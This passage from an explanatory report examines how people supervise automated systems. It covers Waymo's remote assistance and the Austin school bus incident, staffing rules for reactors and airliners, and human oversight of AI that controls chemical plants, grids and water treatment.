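Waymo's McNamara argued that delay depends much less on distance than on the route through the network, since the company's two American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office answered that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay for overseas agents is two thirds higher, a difference of 100 milliseconds. Both points are true, but that difference is small next to the few seconds a reply takes.

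Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. A remote driver sees the result of each steering correction only after the signal has gone both ways. If the signal takes 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 35 mph moves 26 feet before the driver sees the result. In the meantime, the driver may steer further because nothing seems to have happened, then have to undo it, which makes the car weave. The delay affects every correction, so the errors can build up.

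A remote assistant sends advice once, and the car does its own steering. Advice to go around a parked truck on the left is still good half a second later unless the scene changes, for example if the truck pulls out. Markey's office noted that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous, so each company sets its own limit.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving, which it limits to 10 mph. It is also one of the two that did not disclose their delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether that limit is low enough.

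### The school bus in Austin

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the company's trouble with school buses to its software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

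Waymo installed a software fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17 and decided on the formal recall on December 2. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined because it believed the new software was sufficient.

The incident of January 12, 2026, therefore took place eight weeks after the correction. East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction at that point, a turning lane and no barrier. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane. The Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, and the video reviewed by the NTSB gives this sequence:

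1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle had done so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car's software asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. The agent in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind followed it.

The human was supposed to be the safeguard, but the car was already correctly stopped when it requested human input. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there until the bus left.

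The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". Markey's office suggested that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely to fully explain the answer, because the car was stationary and the stop arms were still out when it moved off. The wording may have contributed, because the prompt combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" does not show which one the agent was answering. The agent may also have seen other traffic driving past.

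Waymo says that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it checks this in every release. That assurance does not cover a case like this, because the agent supplied a fact and the car chose the path. In its correction, Waymo told the cars to stay put for a school bus with its lights flashing, but a rule like that may no longer apply once an agent has said there is no such bus.

The software would need to be cautious about accepting a "No", even from very good agents. Suppose, hypothetically, that it estimates a 90% chance that it has detected a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, 900 involve a bus with active signals, and the agents wrongly say "No" in 9 of them. The other 100 do not, and the agents rightly say "No" in 99. A car that always obeyed a "No" would therefore pass a loading school bus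 in 9 of 108 cases, or one in twelve. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer against its own evidence.

By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported. The district again asked Waymo to stay off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons. The NTSB later added a March 25 pass to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

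On November 6, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, and six violations that schools in Atlanta recorded. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to have recorded the car.

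The number of these incidents that involved a remote agent is not public. If most did not, the software is still the main problem. If many did, Waymo will also have to change the questions its cars send to remote agents and how the cars use the answers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until early 2028.

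### Remedies

#### Better displays

A display can show operators a process's expected values next to its actual ones. Bainbridge was skeptical of this, because people do not watch a display that almost never shows a problem, and a computer that has the expected values could make the comparison itself. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until compensation is no longer possible. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually.

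*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested displays that show what the automation is doing. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment found no such benefit when it carried out whole procedures. A driverless car is closer to automation that carries out whole procedures, so companies should not assume that showing agents more of what the software is doing will help them catch its mistakes.

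A narrower change might have helped in Austin. The screen could state what the car will do after each answer, such as "If you answer No, the car will drive past this vehicle." Splitting the question in two would also remove the ambiguity. Both changes are cheap, and a company could test them on recorded scenes before using them on the road.

#### Rotation and breaks

If attention fades within half an hour, supervisors who watch continuously should be replaced about that often. But each new supervisor needs time to understand the situation. If each one spent 15 minutes beside the previous supervisor before starting a half-hour watch, each turn would take 45 minutes of staff time, and the employer would need one and a half people for every seat. Few employers will pay for that unless a regulator requires it.

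Agents who answer requests need rotation less, because the requests break the monotony. Their breaks mainly protect against fatigue. May Mobility's ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked is sensible for people with a steady flow of questions, but it would be too short for someone watching a quiet screen. Tesla also uses software to detect inattentive operators. This may catch someone who has dozed off, but not an agent who is looking straight at a bus and misjudges the situation.

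#### Deliberate test events

People watch more closely when failures happen more often, so some researchers have suggested adding artificial ones. Bainbridge warned against faking computer failures because operators would stop trusting the computer. Testing operators with recorded scenes is safer. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards.

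Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training and samples agents' live work for quality. By mixing recorded scenes with known answers into a normal shift, an employer could also measure how often agents are wrong when they do not know they are being tested. An agent would have to answer about 300 of these tests in a row correctly before the employer could be 95% confident that the true error rate is under 1%. At ten tests a shift, that would take six working weeks. The tests must also stop when real requests are waiting.

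Employers should also consider whether they reward speed. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional judges its agents on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Quick answers keep the queue short, but an agent who feels hurried is more likely to glance at a yellow vehicle and guess what it is.

#### Asking for help early

The earlier the car sends a request, the more time the agent has to respond. At 35 mph, a car that sends a request ten seconds ahead is still more than 500 feet from the problem and may not have to stop. Stopping first gives the agent even more time, provided the car is in a safe place to stop.

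The form of a car's request for help matters as well as its timing. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the agent may approve or replace. This is quick, but it makes errors of commission more likely, because approving a plausible plan is easier than thinking of a different one. A neutral question avoids that problem, but the agent can still answer it wrongly, as the Austin case shows. More frequent requests also fill the queue, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

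#### Staying safe without an answer

Bainbridge's advice on shutdowns is still the most useful of these remedies. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the equipment should do it automatically. If the process has to keep running, people can handle only the failures that give them several minutes to work out the problem. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable.

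The robotaxi companies follow much of this advice. Motional's cars, for example, come to a controlled stop if the connection fails. Such designs protect against a missing reply, but a wrong reply may still cause a car to drive off when it could have waited safely.

Companies could deal with this by requiring a second agent's agreement only for answers that would be dangerous if wrong. An agent who wrongly says that a school bus is loading delays the passenger by a minute or two, but one who wrongly says that it is not may cause a child's death, so only a "No" would need a second agent to agree. With the percentages used earlier, a second independent "No" would reduce the chance of error from one in twelve to about one in 1,100. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake. For school buses, the car could also just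 wait until the bus moves.

### The case for keeping people involved

People can still contribute to safety. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The nuclear simulator results are consistent with this, since more automation did not produce the expected harm among expert operators. In Santa Monica, the agent could not have prevented the collision but was able to call 911.

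In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied Bainbridge's argument to the human factors profession. They argued that the profession's main solutions, which are training, procedures, design and automation, can increase the problem they are meant to reduce. For example, a company that responds to every wrong answer with another rule gives its agents more to remember in the few seconds they have. This argument supports testing a remedy before adopting it, but does little to justify leaving agents without one.

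It is also unfair to compare remote agents with perfect drivers, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin without advice from a remote agent in Michigan.

People caught the original software fault, but not from a remote assistance desk. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded other cases, and the school district passed them to the police. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed these cases becoming more frequent and found the cause. The last affected car received its new software on November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from the fault in that time.

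## When may a reactor or an airliner run with a smaller crew?

Robotaxi companies mostly decide how many people to have on duty, but the law sets a minimum crew for US reactors and European airliners. A company that wants a smaller crew must show a regulator that safety will not suffer. NuScale Power, an American reactor company, showed this in 2021 for a crew of three running up to 12 small reactors. Aircraft makers have not yet shown it for a single pilot at the controls during cruise.

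### A number set in law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its minimum crew rule in July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to later NRC guidance. The rule, section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets minimum numbers for two kinds of licensed staff. Operators may handle the controls, and senior operators may also direct other operators. The table gives the minimum number of each required on site per shift when every reactor is running.

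| Site | Senior operators | Operators | Licensed people per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |

U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require one senior operator and one operator at a site whose only reactor is shut down. They also require a licensed person at the controls of every fueled reactor.

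Like a fixed ratio for robotaxis, a legal minimum crew size is easy to enforce but does not show whether the crew suits the plant. NRC's *Issue 175* summarizes a 1990s study, which found that plants had not set their staffing systematically, although methods for doing so existed. At every plant surveyed, the required number of licensed operators matched the legal minimum. The numbers of other staff varied widely, and plants often gave people extra emergency tasks that no regulation required.

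The table also has no entry for more than two running reactors operated from one control room. A company with a design the table doesn't cover has to ask for an exemption and justify its own crew size.

### A number justified by analysis

NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, known as NUREG-1791, tells the agency's reviewers how to judge such a request. The proposed crew has to keep the public about as safe as the table would. Much of the analysis comes from NUREG-0711, a guide that divides the human factors work on a plant into 12 elements, according to the NRC. Four steps matter most for crew size:

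1. List the functions. Engineers write down what the plant must do to stay safe, such as stopping the chain reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material.
2. Assign each function to people or machines. To remove heat, an operator could start a pump, a controller could start it automatically, or the water could circulate by itself as it warms.
3. Analyze the tasks left for people. Analysts work out how long each one takes, how long the plant allows, and which tasks could coincide.
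4. Test crews in a simulator. The scenarios should include the conditions that are hardest for the crew.

The third step often determines the crew size. Suppose an operator needs 4 minutes to close off a leak and must do it within 20. One person could handle five reactors in turn. If one event caused leaks at 12 reactors at once, the plant would need three people. If each reactor could safely wait 12 hours, one would be enough. An analysis that considers only one reactor at a time can therefore badly underestimate the crew needed. San Francisco's blackout caused the same kind of surge for Waymo's remote agents.

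### NuScale's crew of three

NuScale designed a plant in which up to 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each share one control room. The existing rule would have required up to 12 people at the controls. In 2015 the company proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant. In August 2016 two crews each worked through three difficult scenarios, and NRC staff audited one of the two weeks of tests, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC accepted the six-operator plan.

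NuScale then asked for three: one operator and two senior operators. The NRC approved this in May 2021, and its evaluation appears in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). Only two of the three have to be in the control room, while the third may be elsewhere on the site. NuScale wrote new scenarios to test the smaller crew:

- One reactor suffers core damage that the crew cannot prevent, which puts them under stress.
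- A reactor has a severe accident of a kind that can occur at low power or during a shutdown, and other faults occur at a second reactor.
- One event affects every reactor, and the crew has to shut all of them down by hand.

The crews completed every task except an administrative job with no deadline, which they put aside to deal with a reactor. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, average scores for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the core damage scenario. Scores for awareness of the plant's condition averaged 97%.

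These results are good, but the sample is very small. The 2016 test put two crews through three scenarios, for a total of six runs. Even if all six succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The participants in the later test had taken part in earlier NuScale trials and had 30 more hours of simulator training. All three crew members were in the control room from the start, although the plan lets one be away. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale Power said that two people could begin stabilizing the plant and that the third would have ample time to return.

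The approval therefore depends more on the reactor than on the crew's scores. NuScale's analysis relies on no operator action in a design-basis event, an accident that the plant must be built to withstand. In rarer accidents, after several safety systems have failed, two human actions are important, and one person has plenty of time to do either from the control room. The NRC made these features conditions of the approval, so a design that required more of its operators would need a new analysis.

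The plan also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC had required at every plant from January 1980 to give the crew independent advice in an emergency. NuScale reviewed the advisor's 32 tasks, found that most duplicated the supervisor's, and gave the rest to the other crew members. The second senior operator can check the supervisor's decisions, but less independently than the advisor could, because that operator is busy running reactors. However, no design-basis event requires an immediate decision.

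Crew size has a large effect on the cost of a small reactor. The staffing table requires five licensed people for two 1,000-megawatt reactors sharing a control room, or one for every 400 megawatts. NuScale's crew of three covers 600 megawatts, or 200 per person, compared with 100 per person for the original crew of six. Each seat staffed around the clock takes about five employees, so reducing the crew from six to three saves roughly 15 licensed people.

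The evidence for the three-person crew comes from simulators rather than an operating plant. Utility Dive reported that the NRC has since approved a 462-megawatt NuScale design with larger modules. The company was still looking for its first US customer at the time. A plant with this design would have to show that it still meets the staffing plan's conditions before using the plan.

### Part 53 and plants that do not rely on people

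In March 2026, the NRC announced a new licensing route, Part 53 (NRC, 2026). The route is optional and took effect on April 29, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Part 53 has no staffing table, so the applicant proposes the minimum number, positions and qualifications of its operators, as NRC staff guidance explains. The NRC approves the plan together with the plant's license. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the company must keep the approved crew until it has permanently shut the plant and removed the fuel from the reactor.

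Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility, people help keep an accident under control, and the company must use human factors analysis to show that its crew is large enough in every mode of operation. At a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility, the safety analysis does not rely on human action. The company still needs enough people to monitor the fueled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times, under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*.

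People who run a self-reliant plant are "generally licensed" reactor operators. Under the rule, anyone who holds the job and has passed the company's approved program is licensed automatically. These operators do not apply individually to the NRC or need the medical clearance required of other reactor operators, but the company reports their names every year. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) estimated that this saves about two million dollars per facility, based on its analysis of the proposed rule.

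The rule does not specify where operators must work. In both classes of plant, they must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are. The NRC extended this requirement to interaction-dependent plants after a commenter pointed out that their operators might work off site. One person may hold a license for several comparable plants, even if the plants are far apart, as long as one company runs them all. The engineer who advises the crew may also work remotely, and the NRC's reviewers then consider how quickly that engineer answers a call.

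Losing the connection should matter less at a self-reliant plant, because its safety cannot depend on receiving a command. A company would find it much harder to justify running an interaction-dependent plant remotely, because it would have to show that the crew could still do its part after a communications failure.

Part 53 also lets a plant automatically change its output to follow demand, as long as an unsafe demand can be rejected immediately. An automatic protection system or an automated control system can do this instead of a person.

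#### Objections and replies

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted the definition of a self-reliant plant to include a time limit, and suggested 72 hours or seven days without human intervention. It warned that few plants would qualify without a limit. The NRC refused because the right period depends on the design. A plant has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. This is the better rule, since a plant that is safe for 72 hours may still need human intervention on the fourth day.

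The NRC softened a related requirement. A commenter feared that every layer of a plant's protection would have to work without people, which would be impractical. The final text requires only that adequate protection not depend on any important human action, so operators may still provide an extra layer.

Another commenter asked the NRC to list digital software and controls among the accepted protections against human failure. The NRC declined because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design. Applicants may still use automation to meet the criteria if they show that it is good enough.

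One commenter wanted generally licensed operators to have individual licenses and medical checks, as operators elsewhere do. The NRC replied that these operators have minimal effect on safety, so they need less oversight. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, asked for one manager with authority over everything on a shift, which the NRC called overly restrictive. The new code for autonomous ships, by contrast, makes one master responsible for each ship at all times.

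Another complaint was that state officials and the public would struggle to follow staffing rules that differ from plant to plant. The NRC answered that the approved plans will be public and similarly organized. This only partly meets the objection, because judging a staffing plan takes some knowledge of the reactor, which reading the 1983 table does not.

#### The microreactor rule

A separate rule for microreactors, which the NRC (2026) proposed as Part 57 on April 24, 2026, could go further. The agency took comments until June 15 and asked specifically about remote and autonomous operation (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*). Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had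 finalized under the executive order behind Part 57. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July that the agency had also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing.

### One pilot during cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. They already allow one pilot to fly alone while the other sleeps for up to 45 minutes, under a procedure called controlled rest. The pilot who slept then has 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control.

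Aircraft makers want to introduce "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. The aviation agency EASA commissioned a study of the idea, which used two simulator experiments, a large survey, interviews and earlier research. The version in the experiments left one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other needed to wake up and catch up on the state of the flight.

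Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could currently show that flying with a smaller crew is as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not prove that smaller crews are unsafe. The researchers could not judge how well several planned systems would work because the manufacturers did not share details of them. Three hazards also remained unresolved.

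#### Incapacitation

If the pilot at the controls has a stroke or falls asleep, another person or a monitoring system has to notice. In an older experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers want any replacement for the other pilot to perform as well, but they found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may make them unreliable, and pilots are unlikely to accept body-worn sensors. Software could look for illogical commands, but a pilot may give no commands for long periods in cruise.

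Cabin crew could check on the pilot, for example every 15 minutes. A pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait 7.5 minutes on average for someone to notice, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Fatigue is a problem too, not just rare medical emergencies. In one simulator experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

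#### Sleep inertia

People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect on how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the harder case of a fire that starts while that pilot is asleep. Crews also found it difficult to work as a team again after the rest.

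Pilots in the experiments had trouble keeping to a fixed recovery period. They thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and wait during an emergency. A loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for recovery. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

#### Cross-checking

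Two pilots routinely check each other's actions. A pilot who checks their own work can easily repeat an error. In one experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a sick passenger made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Software can check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces the second pilot's check in every situation.

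Toilet breaks are another obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, less than the 150 minutes in the experiments. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the controls to someone who may be half asleep.

#### Manufacturers and unions

The manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already highly automated, and that new systems and procedures, such as pilot monitoring and regular visits from cabin crew, can make up for the missing pilot.

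The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes the plan. It says the purpose is longer duty times and the industry's next step is single-pilot flights. The study gives some support to the suspicion about duty times. Assuming that the legal limits would stay as they are, Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit. An airline would pay for new equipment and training and get little in return unless regulators later allowed longer duty periods.

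EASA paused its work on single-pilot rules in mid-2025. It will reconsider only after companies have developed and rigorously tested "smart cockpit" systems, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) attributed the pause partly to union opposition and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots welcomed the findings but acknowledged that they were not final.

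### What happens if nobody acts?

EASA's researchers and the NRC both ended up asking, in effect, what happens if the human does nothing. The table applies this question to the NuScale plant and to an airliner with the equipment the researchers assumed it would have.

| Situation | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Design-basis accident at a NuScale reactor | The plant's safety features control the accident |
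| Rarer NuScale accident, after several safety systems fail | The reactor may need one of two simple actions, with a large time margin |
| Normal cruise with the autopilot on | The aircraft keeps flying, but someone eventually has to land it |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | The autopilot flies the avoidance maneuver |
| Loss of cabin pressure | The aircraft descends automatically, but pilots without masks may lose consciousness |
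| Fire, or a sudden change in speed after an autopilot fault | The danger grows, because a pilot has to respond at once |

A reactor can shut down, and some designs then cool themselves, but an airliner has no comparable safe state until it is on the ground. This difference explains why the NRC could accept the loss of an independent adviser while EASA's researchers would not accept the loss of a second pilot. The nearest equivalent to a self-cooling reactor would be an airliner that could choose an airport and land itself after a failure, with both pilots unconscious.

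Passing this test does not protect against a person who does the wrong thing, as Waymo's remote agent did in Austin. Part 53 partly covers this by accepting engineered protections against human failures. A company with a very small crew should test how its system responds to wrong commands as thoroughly as it tests the response to missing ones.

The test also doesn't cover the rest of the workforce. A Part 53 staffing plan must still specify who will handle maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry, firefighting, security and emergency response. The NRC proposed requiring companies to state how many people they need for this work, but dropped the requirement after the industry called it excessive.

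## Who oversees AI that controls plants, grids and water systems?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves a reactor's crew before the plant starts, but when AI runs part of a chemical works or doses a town's water, the owner mostly decides who supervises it. The main international guidance is voluntary. Owners have made very different choices. California's grid operator treats AI output as advice, while a South Korean water company lets AI set the chlorine dose.

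### The layers of a control system

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to show where AI fits. The waterworks examples in the table are added for illustration.

| Level | Equipment | In a waterworks | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Chlorine analyzer | Supplies data for training models |
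| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the dosing pump's speed | Small trained models that detect anomalies or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Display for the disinfection process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Records from the whole works | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning and purchasing | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported data |

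The controller at level 1 is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment. Protective equipment normally has its own sensors and logic, so it still works when the ordinary controls fail.

The level does not show how much authority the AI has. The AI may only forecast, for example, tomorrow's water demand. It may advise an operator to change a set-point (the target value that a controller tries to hold), enter the new set-point itself, or move the valve directly. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), the automation company Yokogawa distinguished AI that suggests set-points from AI that enters them. If the operator is too busy to respond, a suggested change is not made, but an entered one takes effect.

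### Plants where AI has control

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the company handed over this job:

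1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained a model on it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score.
2. They checked the model's actions and sent it back for more training if an action was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The model then took control within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block unsafe actions, stayed on.

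Operators can stop the model at any time and return to conventional control. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product, and over the following year the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the model's formal adoption that March, and it has been in use for more than four years. The plant's owner reported these results at the vendor's conference, and they cover only one column. The six months of review are still strong evidence of care, because operators had about 17,500 chances to disagree with the model if it made a recommendation every 15 minutes.

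In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger system at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions, so operators can probably take back control through that system, as they can at ENEOS. Cook (2025) reported that the plant uses 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needs less manual intervention.

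South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone furthest in using AI to control drinking water treatment. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI that controls all eight treatment processes, including dosing with chlorine and with coagulant, which makes dirt clump together. Software classifies the incoming water into one of ten types, such as high turbidity or excessive algae, and predicts the right dose. It recalculates every one to five minutes, whereas staff who relied on laboratory tests took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. K-water first used the system at its Hwaseong works and has extended it to 43 plants.

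The Hwaseong plant has 25 employees, who work in teams of four, and human involvement in setting chemical doses is minimal, according to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. The World Economic Forum credited the system with 19% lower chemical use and a 42% gain in labor efficiency, in a citation quoted in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. In the slides, Shin promises "zero human error", which is too strong because people chose the training data and can make mistakes in choosing it. The slides also do not state who may override a dose. Presumably someone on each team can, but K-water should publish the answer because it is developing an international standard for such plants and has projects in Indonesia and Vietnam.

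Another South Korean project uses software rather than a person to check the AI's actions. In a trial that Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025, the control software tested its actions on a digital twin, a running simulation of the plant, before applying them. This can catch harmful actions, unless the simulation shares the AI's mistaken assumptions.

### Grid control rooms

Grid operators mostly limit AI to forecasting and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give control-room staff recommendations in real time. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs its AI model on site, so sensitive grid data can stay in the building.

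California's grid operator, the California ISO, uses AI agents to review outage requests. The owner of a power line or generator files one before taking it out of service for repairs. Staff have to check each request because two outages that are harmless separately may together overload a third line. The ISO does this for much of the western United States and receives about 700 new requests a day, which take analysts roughly 40 hours to review. Each night, its agents now analyze more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies before the reviewers start work. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system.

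The human reviewers make the final decision. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised this on the ISO's behalf in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, when the project was still a pilot. The promise is fairly easy to keep for maintenance planned at least a day ahead, because a reviewer has time to reject a bad recommendation before anyone opens a breaker.

Language models have weaknesses that make grid engineers wary of giving them more authority. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warns that the models produce categories of data that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions, Khuhro reports. The laboratory's design therefore has AI agents call conventional power-flow software, which uses physics to calculate whether a proposed action would overload a line.

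### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on December 3, 2025. Three are American (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), and the others are the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Four of their recommendations bear directly on supervision:

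- **Active control:** Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes.
- **Fallback:** Every process that uses AI needs a way back to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also set thresholds of poor performance at which the plant stops using the AI.
- **Logging:** The log should record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If the AI acted through an operator's account, an investigator could not tell whether the software, the operator or an intruder had opened a valve.
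- **Language models:** These "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", since they can produce plausible but false answers.

The agencies call for limits, not a ban, but don't say how to decide which actions need a person. ENEOS's model runs without a human in the loop, but the plant has the fixed limits, fallback and separate safety systems that the agencies recommend. The guidance would be more useful if it distinguished a controller like that from one with no limits.

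CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI governance to involve senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer; specialists in OT, IT and AI; and the cybersecurity team. They also want AI vendors to take part from procurement to operation. Shift operators are not listed separately, although the agencies want them at regular performance reviews. Operators should be involved in governance from the start, because they will be the ones switching the AI off at night. Charlotte Water, a utility in North Carolina, has involved employees in its AI framework, according to Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

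The agencies also advise owners to write some of this authority into contracts. The contracts should require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and should let owners control when AI features are on or off. Without that control, an update could add AI to a utility's pump controllers that only the vendor can disable.

The document's guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT. In its press release, the NSA (2025) advised integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. European law goes further for some of these systems, as discussed in the section on accidents.

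### Example: AI that adjusts a chlorine dose

A waterworks adds chlorine to kill germs. The water uses up some of it, and the rest, called the residual, protects the water on its way through the pipes. Too little residual lets germs survive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink. In this invented example, the normal dose is 2.0 milligrams per liter (mg/L), and the water uses up 1.2 mg/L, which leaves a residual of 0.8 mg/L.

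| Layer | What it does | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Proposes a dose every five minutes to keep the residual at 0.8 mg/L | Process engineer |
| Fixed limits in the PLC | Keep the dose between 1.5 and 3.0 mg/L and let it move by at most 0.1 every five minutes | Control engineer |
| Approval | Holds any dose more than 0.3 mg/L away from the last approved one until a person agrees | Shift operator |
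| Conventional controller | Doses in proportion to the flow of water when the AI is off | Control engineer |
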